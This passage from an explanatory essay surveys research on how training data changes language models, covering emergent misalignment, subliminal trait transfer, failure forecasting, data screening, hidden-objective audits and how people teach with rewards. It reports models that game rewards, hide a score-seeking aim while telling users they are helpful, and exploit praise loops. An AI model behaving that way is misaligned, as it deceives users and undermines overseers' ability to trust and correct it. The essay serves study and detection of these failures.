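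These conversations made up 5% of the training, and the rest was OpenAI's standard mixture. A comparison model received the same amount of training on the standard mixture alone. The model trained on good behaviour did better than the comparison model on 44 of 53 other evaluations, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the model was significantly worse on three.

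In a narrower test, the extra conversations were all about health. The model improved on 17 evaluations outside health, including tests of deception and of reward hacking in code. A model whose extra conversations excluded health and science also improved on health questions. The training therefore helped even when the tests covered a different subject.

This fits the persona account but is less surprising than emergent misalignment. Admitting that a medical study may not exist and admitting that a program doesn't work take much the same honesty, so the model may have learned a few widely useful habits without any deeper change of character. The researchers also trained both models on inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, and the model with the good training deteriorated less. They say further work is needed to find out why. OpenAI ran the experiment on its own models and designed some of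 the evaluations, so independent replication would be valuable.

### Stating a belief and training it in

Developers often give a model a character by training it on samples of how that character talks. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with harmless-looking material in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They wrote a few hundred reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the point of view of someone with a particular belief about themselves. The six beliefs included being incapable and being capable. The researchers trained ten models on each belief in turn, then gave them a questionnaire with 96 situations and six possible replies to each, one per belief.

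A "belief" here means a consistent pattern in the replies a model favours. The training examples contained only immediate reactions, but the pattern spread to questions about coping, memory and the causes of events. Before training, models chose the reply that matched a given belief on 16.7% of these questions, the rate expected by chance. After training, they chose it on 31% to 41%. Training also affected unrelated tasks. On factual questions they could answer, models trained to sound incapable replied "I don't know" roughly three to six times as often as those trained to sound capable. A company that trains a model to seem modest and relatable could therefore make it less informative.

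The researchers also put the belief in a prompt, as a description of the character. This changed the model's choices too, but apparently more shallowly. When they controlled for how closely each reply resembled the training text in meaning, the prompt's effect fell from 0.28 to 0.02, but fine-tuning still had an effect of 0.51. The prompt may mostly have led models to pick replies that sounded right, while fine-tuning also affected replies that bore little resemblance to the examples. This is another reason not to treat a prompt as a preview of fine-tuning. The trained belief also persisted when the researchers gave the model a different role.

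Presenting the examples differently weakened the effect but did not remove it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of matching replies rose by 22 points when the reactions were the model's own replies, by 16.5 when they were the thoughts of someone called Sam, and by 11 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. The trained models gave misaligned answers to at most 0.1% of the usual questions about emergent misalignment, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed the change.

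### Descriptions of AI users

Training text that describes only people can also affect how a model treats them. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) created four sets of documents about how people use AI, all based on the same 1,625 situations. The sets differed mainly in the motive they gave most users: helping others, exploiting others, advancing their own careers or lives legitimately, or just finishing the task. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-32B on each set.

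They then had the models play a game in which a player starts with $10 and can send some of it to a partner. The amount sent triples, and the partner decides how much to return. The model that had read about exploitative users sent an average of $0.08 when the partner was a person who had returned little in ten earlier exchanges, but $7.19 when the partner was a random device with the same record. The model that had read about helpful users sent $4.30 to the person and $5.40 to the device. Reluctance to risk money therefore can't alone explain why the first model sent the person so little.

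This model also attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the others. In a simulation where five agents shared a limited resource, adding one copy of it to four cooperative agents led all 15 groups to exhaust the resource. Most of the main results also appeared in a second model, OLMo, but the contrast between people and devices was less distinctive, as both versions of OLMo sent more to the device.

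AI companies publish reports about fraud and other misuse of their products, and these reports may end up in the training data of later models. The people who write them want to inform readers and probably don't think they are influencing an AI system. The experiment doesn't show how large this influence is, because its documents presented exploitation as the main reason people use AI, which a normal report on misuse would not do. But the models' stated beliefs about users shifted even when these documents made up only 1% of the training text.

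### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Someone who read the training data in these experiments carefully could at least have suspected a problem. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that careful reading does not always give grounds for suspicion. They gave one model, the teacher, a trait such as a love of owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any reference to the trait from the lists and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on what remained. The student became more likely to name the owl when asked for its favourite animal, an effect they called subliminal learning.

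In their experiments it worked only when the teacher and student came from the same base model. A simplified calculation shows why a shared origin helps. Suppose both models start with the same weights and the teacher's trait comes from a small change to them, d. Let J describe how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J·d. One small training step towards the teacher's outputs, with step size s, changes the student's weights by:

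student's change = s × Jᵀ · J · d

Multiplying this by d shows whether it moves the student towards the teacher. The result is s × |J·d|², which can't be negative, so the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the outputs are about. If the student started from different weights, it would have a different J, and this guarantee would not hold.

Unrelated models can still pass on traits, but much more weakly. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many pairs of small models from the Pythia and OLMo families and compared each student with control students whose teacher lacked the trait. The table shows how often a student was more likely than any control to name the chosen animal, and the typical gain when it was.

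| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 points |
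| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Researchers disagree about what in the numbers carries the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out that in earlier work, shuffling the numbers in an answer destroyed the signal, which suggests that their order matters. But Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, keeping only how often each number appeared. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models, so the answer may depend on the model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes work that traces most of the effect to a few places in the text where teachers with different traits would have written different things.

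The persona account doesn't explain subliminal learning well, because a reader can't infer anything about the writer's character from a list of numbers. The two effects may still have something in common inside the network. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* also cites evidence that the teacher's system prompt acts much like adding a fixed direction to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns a similar direction from the numbers.

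A student model can learn more than a favourite animal from numbers its teacher generated. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher that switched to French after a female name, and a student that partly learned the same rule from numbers alone. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that the numbers sometimes strengthen a related trait more than the teacher's own, so a test for the original trait could miss the change. Developers often train one model on another's output, and they can't rule out this kind of influence by reading that output, however carefully.

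## Can developers predict or trace the effects of training?

Before publishing their discovery of emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues checked whether other researchers would have expected it. They gave them a long list of possible results, some real and others merely plausible, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility towards humans. Owain Evans, who directs the group behind the discovery, called this a "little survey" in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. He said the respondents did not know that the team already had a surprising result.

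*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study, takes the responses as evidence of "an alarming gap in our understanding of model alignment". The survey supports a narrower conclusion, because it asked how surprising the results would be, not how likely they were. Respondents might have expected no bad answers, or just fewer than the 20% the selected questions produced.

The researchers who discovered the effect hadn't predicted it either. Slides for *Emergent Misalignment* by Betley, Tan and colleagues call it "a coincidental discovery". In an earlier project on whether models can describe their own learned behaviour, the team asked a version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code whether it was aligned with human values, and it answered "No". *Finding Emergent Misalignment* lists ways they could have missed the effect. For example, they might have published the earlier paper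 without further experiments, or OpenAI's automatic check on training files might have been slightly stricter. The effect was very weak with 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000.

Martin Randall, commenting on an online post by Betley and colleagues, wrote that the paper's result was a surprise but seemed obvious in hindsight. He argued that developers train models so heavily to be helpful, honest and harmless that the models learn the three as a single idea. He also predicted that the effect would be stronger in models with this training. Later experiments at OpenAI gave this prediction little support. GPT-4o became about as misaligned without safety training as with it, and o3-mini became more misaligned without it. This was only a partial test, because OpenAI had still trained the versions without safety training to be helpful.

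Those experiments appear in the replies to referees that Nature published with Betley's *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. The referees disagreed about how surprising the result was. One called the jump from insecure code to hatred of humans "very surprising". Another said that earlier research explained it, because a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, so narrow training could remove refusals on every subject. However, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report that models trained on insecure code typically still refuse explicit harmful requests, while models trained to accept such requests don't become broadly misaligned. The second referee's explanation seems to fit the original result, but it implies the opposite of both these findings.

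### Forecasting failures from the training data

One unexpected result is little evidence of how well anyone can predict the effects of training in general. In *Alignment Forecasting* (September 2026), Chen, Lee and colleagues published a broader test. Each question in the test names a model, a set of training examples and a failure mode, such as deception or sycophancy. The forecaster estimates the probability that training the model on those examples will make the failure meaningfully more common. The researchers built more than 5,000 questions from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, and trained the models to find out the answers.

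Ten of the datasets each taught one failure in one subject, using 1,000 examples that an automatic safety monitor had failed to flag. Another six contained verified answers to harmless questions about subjects such as astronomy and music theory. The researchers made the other 16 by mixing bad examples into two real collections of training conversations at rates of 0%, 10%, 25% or 50%.

To measure a failure, the researchers used 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one bad option out of four. In one question on sycophancy, a user says that putting all their savings into high-risk investments is "a bold and smart move", and the bad option congratulates them. Each model answered every question 20 times. A failure counted as having "emerged" if the rise in bad answers was statistically significant and larger than the shift that harmless training caused in the same model. The second condition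 was needed because, with 200 questions, a rise of about half a percentage point can be statistically significant.

The final test had 426 combinations, and the failure emerged in about 22% of them. Somebody who always answered "no" would therefore be right about 78% of the time but miss every failure. Similarly, if most training runs leave most traits unharmed, a developer who assumes that each new dataset is safe will usually be right, and may come to trust a judgement that has no predictive value.

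Chen and colleagues therefore reported a measure called AUROC, which this strategy cannot inflate. Suppose we pick at random one case in which the failure emerged and one in which it did not. AUROC is the chance that the forecaster gave a higher probability to the case in which it emerged, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(forecast for an emerged case > forecast for a non-emerged case) + ½ × P(the two forecasts are equal)

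A perfect forecaster scores 1. Someone who always answers "no" gives every case the same probability and scores 0.5, the same as guessing. A forecaster who scores 0.65 ranks 35 of every 100 pairs in the wrong order.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model due for training, predicting its own behaviour | 0.45 |
| Leading AI models, asked directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| An open-weight model trained on past outcomes | 0.68 |
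| GPT-5.6 Sol, given four signals about the case | 0.79 |
| A statistical formula using the same four signals | 0.80 |

The leading models received the definition of the failure, sample questions, 100 of the training examples and a description of the model, including its initial failure rate. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best forecaster among them. The experiment found no sign that models have special insight into how their own weights would change. However, the models predicting themselves were weaker than the other forecasters, so they may just have been worse at forecasting.

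### What the four signals measure

The successful method breaks the forecast into parts. One signal, α, is how often this failure emerged in earlier training runs. To get two more, GPT-5 samples 100 to 200 of the 1,000 training examples and reports any corrupting patterns. Another step scores how coherently the examples push a model towards the failure in question (γ), and the highest such score across all the failures becomes a measure of how broadly the data corrupts (B). The last signal, b, is how often the model chose the bad answers before training. A standard formula called a logistic regression turns the signals into a probability, p:

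log(p / (1 − p)) = w₀ + w₁α + w₂γ + w₃B + w₄b

The researchers fitted the weights, w, to results from weaker models and different datasets, then tested the formula on five stronger models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Most of the formula's information about the training data came through B. Whether coding examples push a model towards any kind of bad character is apparently a better predictor of sycophancy than whether they contain flattery. This fits the theory that fine-tuning changes a persona.

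The model's earlier behaviour predicted poorly when used alone, with an AUROC of 0.41, which is worse than guessing. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found something similar when it varied what models read about AI during their initial training. Some models misbehaved much less than others before fine-tuning, but all of them became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three sets of bad examples. Developers therefore have little reason to expect a well-behaved model to resist bad training data.

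Trying the data on a cheaper model first is not a reliable safeguard either. Chen and colleagues showed some forecasters how weaker models had responded to the same dataset, but these forecasters still did worse than the formula. The same data can affect models differently. According to the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuning on insecure code caused almost no emergent misalignment in GPT-4o mini, more in GPT-4o and more still in GPT-4.1. A developer who had first tested the data on GPT-4o mini would have concluded that it was safe.

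### How useful the forecasts are

An AUROC of 0.80 is well above chance but leaves many errors. When the researchers balanced the test so that half the failures emerged, the formula classified 69.7% of cases correctly. If it is equally good at recognising harmful and harmless cases, and 22 cases in 100 are harmful, it would catch about 15 of the 22 and wrongly flag about 24 of the other 78. More than half of its warnings would be wrong. The formula could still be useful if a warning only led to further tests, but a company would be unwise to release a model just because the formula had not flagged it.

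A forecaster can also rank cases well while giving misleading probabilities. The Brier score measures how accurate the probabilities are. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the failure emerged and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. The formula scored 0.134. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well when it had the same signals, but scored 0.206. That is worse than the score of about 0.172 from forecasting 22%, the overall share of failures that emerge, for every case.

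All the forecasters were AI systems, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would do. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models matched or beat humans at similar forecasting. Developers may know things about their own models that these forecasters did not, but they have rarely had the chance to compare thousands of predictions with outcomes, and the formula's accuracy came from such comparisons. Finding out which matters more would require asking developers the same questions.

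The test also measures only part of what developers care about. A model that picks a bad answer from a list may not write one in conversation. Domingues and colleagues also caution that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in quite different ways. Each training run in the test used a small dataset of supervised examples, so the results may not hold for reinforcement learning or for the far larger training runs that produce commercial models.

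### Screening examples before training

Developers can prevent some of these problems by reading the training data and removing visibly flawed examples. But *Position* (2026), which argues that research on misalignment needs stronger evidence, reports misaligned answers after training on examples that were merely odd. The misaligned share of coherent answers was 5.9% (54 of 918) after training on a set that expressed aesthetic preferences and 4.5% (47 of 1,039) after training on one that expressed scatological preferences. Earlier work had found a rate of about 4% after training on insecure code. These effects are small, but a reviewer looking for harmful content would have had no reason to remove the examples.

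Training a model on harmless examples can also make it harmful. Evans and his colleagues trained a model on 90 facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as his taste in music, none of which was objectionable by itself. The model took on Hitler's persona. Qureshi (2026), who interviewed Evans, notes that the data would have passed even a very thorough safety audit. A reviewer might recognise Hitler only by reading the facts together.

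Developers can use persona vectors, which researchers working with Anthropic introduced in 2025, to screen training data without relying on how it looks. Someone describes a trait, such as sycophancy, and a language model writes system prompts that encourage or discourage it, along with questions likely to reveal it. The researchers record the activations of the model they want to train while it answers the questions. They then find a direction for the trait, v, by subtracting the activations for answers that do not show the trait from those for answers that do, the same kind of subtraction that produced the assistant axis.

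To screen a dataset, the researchers take each training prompt and compare the answer in the dataset with the answer that the model would have given anyway:

push towards the trait = average of (activations for the dataset's answer − activations for the model's own answer) · v / |v|

Subtracting the model's own answer matters because a question's subject can affect the score. A question about a film villain might produce activations associated with evil whatever the answer. The change in the model should come from the difference between its own answer and the one in the training data.

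In experiments on two small models, this number predicted fairly well how evil, sycophantic or prone to inventing facts a model would be after training. It also flagged examples in real chat data that a language model had read and judged harmless. For example, training on some romantic role-play conversations made the model more sycophantic. A reviewer might well have objected to those conversations for other reasons, but probably would not have predicted that effect.

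The main weakness of persona vectors is that somebody has to think of the trait first. OpenAI's research on emergent misalignment suggests how hard that can be. The researchers searched the model's activations for features that could increase or reduce misalignment. Betley et al. summarise the five strongest as a toxic persona, sarcastic advice, satire, sarcasm in fiction, and descriptions of what not to do. A developer worried about insecure code might have screened for malice, but would be unlikely to screen for sarcasm. Persona vectors also require access to the model's activations, which customers who fine-tune a company's model over the internet don't have.

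Chen and colleagues also tested whether their method, which needs only the text, could clean a dataset. They started with 1,000 real conversations that had already passed OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data. A language model compared each conversation with the forecast and removed those it classified as showing a predicted failure. On the multiple-choice questions, training on the cleaned data added the least misalignment for three of four models and tied for the least on the fourth. In longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, measured harm rose by 0.09 with the cleaned data and 0.13 with the original, a difference that could have been due to chance. In some comparisons, deleting the same number of conversations at random worked about as well. The evidence that the method can predict whether a dataset will do harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that it can identify which examples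 are responsible.

### Finding a hidden objective

After training, developers can study the model itself as well as the data. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well this works by giving a model a hidden aim and challenging other researchers to find it. They trained the model on invented documents claiming that reward models have certain quirks, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of these quirks. It also started exploiting quirks that appeared only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

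Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim or how Marks and colleagues had trained it. Three could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the aim. Their methods included searching the training data for suspicious themes and looking for features in the activations that accompanied odd answers. The fourth team could only question the model, as an ordinary user would, and did not find the aim.

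This is encouraging for developers, who have the same access as the successful teams. But the exercise was easier than most real investigations, because the teams had good reason to think there was something to find. The aim was also single and coherent, and thousands of documents described it. If a change came from many slight biases in unrelated examples, searching the training data might turn up nothing that looked like a cause.

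Developers can also read the reasoning that some models write out before answering. In Anthropic's experiments on cheating at coding tasks, some models reasoned that their real goal was to get as much reward as possible and that people would not like this, then told the user that their goal was to be helpful. Evans told 80,000 Hours that reading such reasoning is probably quite useful for detecting misalignment in current models. He added that misaligned models don't always reveal their misalignment this way, and that the reasoning can be confusing even in normal models. Written reasoning can show developers what has changed in a model, but not which part of the training changed it.

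### Attributing behaviour to training examples

Methods of data attribution try to answer that question directly. In principle the test is simple:

influence of example i = behaviour after training on everything − behaviour after training on everything except i

For the 6,000 examples of insecure code, this would mean 6,000 more training runs, so researchers estimate the influence instead. Let F measure the behaviour, for example as the log-probability of a particular harmful answer, and let Lᵢ be the loss on example i, the number that training tries to reduce. The gradient, written ∇, lists how much a quantity changes as each weight changes. A small training step of size s on example i changes the weights by −s∇Lᵢ, and therefore changes the behaviour by about:

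change in F ≈ −s × (∇F · ∇Lᵢ)

The score is positive if the weight changes that make the training example more likely also make the harmful answer more likely. More elaborate versions account for the effect of the other examples. One of Betley's co-authors suggested calculating this score for every pair of training example and test question, then looking for patterns. A Nature referee also asked for this kind of analysis. The researchers replied that it was a great question, but that answering it would be a substantial project in its own right.

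Emergent misalignment is a difficult case for such methods because its cause seems to be spread over the whole dataset. In the original experiments, 500 different examples were not enough to produce it and 2,000 produced very little. Removing any one of the 6,000 examples in the full dataset would presumably make almost no difference. The examples ranked most influential might therefore be only slightly better specimens of insecure code than the rest.

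Attribution is more promising when a behaviour comes from a distinct part of the data. Chen and colleagues cite two methods published in 2026, one by Murray and colleagues and another by Xiao and Aranguri, that trace a failure to the examples responsible so that developers can remove them. These methods help only after somebody has trained a model and noticed the failure, and the developer then has to train again.

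Developers may identify the examples that changed a model without knowing which property of those examples mattered. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), researchers made models misaligned and then trained them on good examples. A handful seemed enough to reverse the misalignment, which suggested that it was shallow. But the good and bad examples also differed in length. When the researchers matched the lengths without changing the meaning, the quick and apparently complete recovery disappeared, and further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. An attribution score would have correctly traced the original recovery to the good examples, but it would not have shown whether their content or their length was responsible.

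Researchers found the real reason for the effect by changing one property and repeating the experiment. The experiments with control models trained on secure code, or on insecure code requested for a class, used the same method. It remains the most dependable way to explain an effect of training, but it is slow, and developers have to suspect a property before they can vary it.

### Is training becoming predictable?

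In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that developers do not understand how their own AI systems work. He described these systems as grown more than built. On this view, developers set the conditions and find out afterwards what training has produced. The most common example is emergent misalignment. Betley and his co-authors, who discovered it, told the Nature referees that experienced researchers' surprise at the finding "highlights how little is understood about the origins of unwanted behaviors in language models".

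Evans recounts a similar surprise at Anthropic. The company trained some models to help with any request, including harmful ones, to measure what a model without safeguards could do. These models turned out to have somewhat malicious tendencies of their own, which Anthropic had not intended.

Others point out that developers now change a model's character on purpose and largely succeed. OpenAI presents its experiment on training good behaviour as evidence that models can become both safer and more beneficial. Anthropic has had a separate character training stage since Claude 3 in 2024. If the persona account is right, emergent misalignment itself helps developers predict what training will do.

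Anthropic's description of character training supports the more modest claim that developers can reach an intended result by trying something, measuring it and correcting it, without being able to predict what the first attempt will do. RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* quotes Anthropic as saying that the process "relies on human researchers closely checking how each trait changes the model's behavior". Researchers who could confidently predict the effects would have less need to check each one. The lecture also stresses that the constitution, Anthropic's written list of principles for Claude, is an input to training and not a statement of how the finished model will behave.

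A theory of which traits training favours could reduce this dependence on trial and error. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, has proposed what it calls the behavioral selection model. It treats a "motivation" as a description that helps to predict an AI's decisions and makes no claim about the mechanism inside. A motivation becomes more likely if it leads to behaviour that training reinforces, but how likely it was to begin with also matters. In a simplified form:

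odds after training = odds before training × advantage in training

Suppose a motive to help users starts out 99 times as likely as a motive to get high scores. If the training tasks have no loopholes, both motives lead to the same behaviour, and training doesn't change the odds. If the tasks can be cheated, and each round of training doubles the relative odds of the score-seeking motive, then after ten rounds that motive is about ten times as likely as the motive to help. The developer sees successful answers in both cases and could easily miss the difference.

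Two related proposals examine what determines which motive wins during training. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines how a model's starting point affects reinforcement learning, including how an early lead can grow. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical model to propose the hypothesis that a wider variety of training tasks makes reward-seeking more likely, and that with enough variety even a motive that was very rare at first could win. Both proposals use deliberately simple models, and to apply them a developer would need to know the initial odds of motives that nobody can observe directly. The forecasting experiment suggests that a model's visible behaviour is a poor substitute, since that behaviour predicted so little about the effects of training.

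The two sides disagree more about what counts as a prediction than about the evidence. Developers can reasonably expect that training on honest answers will make a model more honest, and that training on deceptive ones carries a risk of wider harm. They are much worse at predicting how far an effect will spread, which models it will affect, and which harmless-looking examples will cause it. Developers need to know these things before deciding whether a dataset is safe to use, and Amodei's description is still closer to the truth on these points.

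The dispute would be easier to settle if companies wrote down their predictions before each major training run and let someone else compare them with the results. In July 2026, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, called for outside organisations to assess training runs. Chen and colleagues suggest that forecasts could help with such assessments. The assessors could ask developers for forecasts too, including forecasts about traits they did not plan to change.

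## Do people know when they are teaching an AI system, and how do they go about it?

Developers who fine-tune a model know that they are training it, but users may train one without thinking about it, because a company can use their chats and clicks as training data. Most users in Benhammou's small survey said they knew about this use of their feedback, but people who know about it may not think of it when they click a thumbs-up. They may also be wrong about whether a particular click is used for training, since that depends on the company's current policy, the type of account and often the user's settings.

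A click doesn't show whether the person meant to teach the AI anything. When Meta trained a reward model on users' heart reactions, a heart given as a friendly goodbye counted as much as one given after a considered judgement that the message was good.

### Ordinary actions that also teach

A learning thermostat shows more clearly how one action can be both a request and a lesson, because its calculations are simple enough to follow by hand. McAreavey, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users*, describe a smart heating system called Squid, which 18 people in 10 English households used during a seven-week study in early 2023. Squid learned how warm people wanted a room to be at different energy prices. When somebody changed the temperature, it kept to their choice for a limited time and also treated the choice as a training example. After that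 it went back to setting the temperature itself:

temperature = preferred temperature if energy were free + price sensitivity × current price

Squid started with a preferred temperature of 22 degrees and a price sensitivity of −0.245. Suppose that energy costs 30 pence a unit. Squid sets the room to about 14.7 degrees, and somebody who feels cold turns it up to 20. With Squid's initial settings and this price, the learning rule works out as:

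change in price sensitivity ≈ 0.024 × (20 − 14.65) ≈ 0.129

The sensitivity is now about −0.116. When energy next costs 30 pence, Squid will set the heating to 18.6 degrees instead of 14.7, and at 20 pence it will set it to 19.7 instead of 17.1. Someone who turned up the heating for a visitor has also trained the system to spend more after the visitor leaves. They can correct this with further adjustments, but only if they notice it.

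McAreavey and colleagues based Squid on an earlier system. In one version of that system, changing the thermostat setting only taught the system and had no immediate effect on the room. Users found this frustrating and preferred the version that kept to their chosen temperature for a while before using what it had learned. This suggests that they adjusted the thermostat to get heat, whether or not they also knew they were teaching the system.

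Even so, Squid's users seem to have understood its learning feature better than people in previous research did, though they made only limited use of the charts and explanations that came with it. But Squid learned just two numbers, and only from the household it served. A chatbot user has a much harder time connecting one click with its effect on a later model.

### Praise as a message or as a reward

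Even people who know they are teaching may misjudge how the learner will use their feedback. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues described two ways a teacher might expect feedback to work. Suppose parents give a four-year-old a sticker for using the toilet. They may expect the sticker to work as an incentive, so that she uses the toilet again to get another. Or they may expect it to work as a message, from which she works out that using the toilet is the right thing to do.

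For a single action, both lead to the same behaviour, but they can lead to different behaviour when a task has several steps. Suppose a woman is teaching her dog to walk along a path into the house. She gives praise worth +2 for each step forward and a scolding worth −1 for each step back. If the dog takes these as messages, it learns that forward is right and back is wrong, and walks into the house.

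A standard reinforcement-learning program treats feedback as a quantity to collect. It looks for the behaviour with the highest total:

total = f₀ + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + γ³f₃ + …

Here f₀ is the feedback for the next step, f₁ the feedback for the step after that, and so on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later feedback counts. Suppose that the program controls a virtual dog one step from the door. Going in earns 2 and ends the lesson. Stepping back and then forward earns −1 + 2 = 1 and leaves the dog where it was, so it can do the same again. With γ at 0.9, going back and forth indefinitely is worth:

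−1 + 0.9 × 2 − 0.81 × 1 + 0.729 × 2 − … ≈ 4.2

This is more than 2, so the program will keep the dog outside. The owner could offer a larger reward for going in, but it would have to be more than 4.2. If γ were 0.99, it would have to be more than 49, because the program would give more weight to future praise. It would be easier for her to scold as strongly as she praises, so that each lap earns nothing, or to praise the dog only when it arrives.

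Ho and colleagues call such a loop, in which praise outweighs scolding, a positive cycle. A learner that treats feedback as messages avoids the problem because it works out which lesson would best explain the feedback. If teachers give the right feedback 90% of the time, a scolding for a step back has a probability of 0.9 when the lesson is "go into the house" and 0.1 when it is "walk back and forth". If the two lessons are equally likely at first, one scolding makes "go into the house" nine times as likely as the alternative. More praise for steps forward doesn't make the loop attractive, because the learner isn't adding up the praise.

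### How people taught virtual dogs

Ho and colleagues used positive cycles to find out which kind of learner people have in mind. People who think of feedback as an incentive should avoid creating these cycles, or remove them when the learner exploits them, while people who think of it as a message have no reason to worry about them.

In the first experiment, 39 people trained cartoon dogs on a grid of nine tiles. The path ran up the left side and along the top to a house, and the other four tiles were a garden that the dogs had to avoid. Each of 24 dogs made one move, and the participant then chose a response on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5), doing nothing (0) and praise (0.5) to treats (1).

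Of the 39 participants, 36 created at least one loop that a reward-collecting dog could exploit. One loop went along part of the path and back through the garden, and its six steps earned an average of +1.20. A belief that dogs hate being scolded more than they enjoy praise does not explain this. When asked directly, 35 participants said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four rounds of praise to no feedback at all. They understood how the rewards would add up for the dog but didn't apply this when they taught it.

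Ho, Cushman and colleagues reported this work in more detail and added experiments in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019). One experiment addressed the objection that people would naturally use praise and scolding as messages because they are words. Half of the 80 participants could give only physical feedback, such as a shock, a rub or a treat, and the other half could only praise or scold. Of the 40 people in each group, 36 created loops with physical feedback and 35 with verbal feedback.

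The results show more clearly what people were not doing than what they were doing. In the first experiment, 15 participants mostly rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as the message theory predicts. Another 16 praised the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house. They may have wanted to teach it to stay on the path before teaching it where to go. That would also be a kind of message, but a learner that took all praise to mean "this move is correct" would have misinterpreted it.

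### Crediting one's own teaching

The next experiment accidentally showed that people can believe they are influencing a learner when they are not. Each of 37 participants trained a single dog over eight simulated days. The dog's moves were fixed in advance, so it improved in the same way whatever feedback it received. Yet no participant rated the dog as completely unresponsive, and all 37 rated their own training above the midpoint of a seven-point scale.

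These people's daily ratings of the dog's ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with its actual ability. They were wrong only about the cause, and they had little chance of discovering this because none of them saw what the dog would have done with different feedback. Someone who corrects a chatbot for months and sees its answers improve could make the same mistake if the company released a better model for unrelated reasons.

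The experiment also gave the incentive theory some support. Participants praised the dog less as it improved, as a trainer might do to wean an animal off treats. In a longer version with 41 people, the dog performed perfectly for seven days, and by then the total reward for the six-step loop was no longer significantly above zero. But people still clearly praised steps along the way, which could have made the total reward for other loops positive. People also often praise a student less once the student has learned the lesson, so the decline doesn't necessarily show that participants were thinking about incentives.

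### When the learner exploits the praise

A better test is whether people change their approach when they see it failing. In three more experiments, each with 180 participants, the dog or child on the screen actually learned from the feedback. Some participants taught a program that interpreted feedback as messages, while others taught one that collected it as reward. Participants taught for ten simulated days, and each day's lesson ended when the learner reached its goal or had taken ten steps.

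People could teach every type of program to stay on the path but were much more successful at teaching the message-reading programs the whole task. The reward-collecting programs often walked back and forth, earning praise without finishing. Their teachers saw this but did not reduce their praise for the intermediate steps any more than people teaching the other programs did. In one experiment, participants even gave slightly more praise to the programs that planned ahead, which are especially good at exploiting loops.

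The task itself was not too difficult for those programs, since all of them learned it when the researchers simulated a teacher who gave rewards only for reaching the house and punished wrong moves. The problem was also not specific to dogs, because people taught a cartoon four-year-old in much the same way.

The programs that were best at collecting reward tended to be the hardest for people to train. Some of the weaker ones reached the goal more often because they stuck with the first rewarding behaviour they found and never discovered the loop. A person who had successfully trained a weak program could therefore get worse results by giving the same feedback to a more capable one.

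Ho and colleagues note that even people who understand reinforcement learning often make the mistake of creating positive cycles. Designers can prevent these cycles by making a program consider only immediate feedback, but then it can't use what it learns to plan later actions. Designers can also build programs that interpret feedback as a message, and earlier research found that people taught such programs more easily.

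### What this means for teaching a chatbot

Participants in these experiments were not told that they were teaching an AI, and people might behave differently if they knew. The task also had many steps. A thumbs-up for one answer can't create a loop by itself, because both theories predict the same result when feedback covers a single action. Loops become possible when an AI system is rewarded for each step of a long task. For example, a programming system that gets a point for every bug it fixes could earn more by adding bugs and fixing them than by writing a clean program.

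The distinction still matters for a single answer, because a user can praise a chatbot in two ways. Suppose a user asks for a short history of a town and gets a good draft without any dates. If they type "good start, now add the dates", the model can use the whole sentence to work out what they want. If they click a thumbs-up to encourage it and the company trains on the click, the model may become more likely to give similar answers, including ones without dates. Both may feel to the user like saying "you're on the right track", but the click doesn't convey that the draft is unfinished.

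Ho and colleagues also cite research in which people who punished a wrongdoer felt satisfied only if the wrongdoer showed that they understood why they were being punished. This fits the idea that people think of feedback as part of a conversation. A chatbot's convincing apology may similarly satisfy a user who complains, but it is not evidence that a later model will behave differently.

### Giving up money to teach fairness

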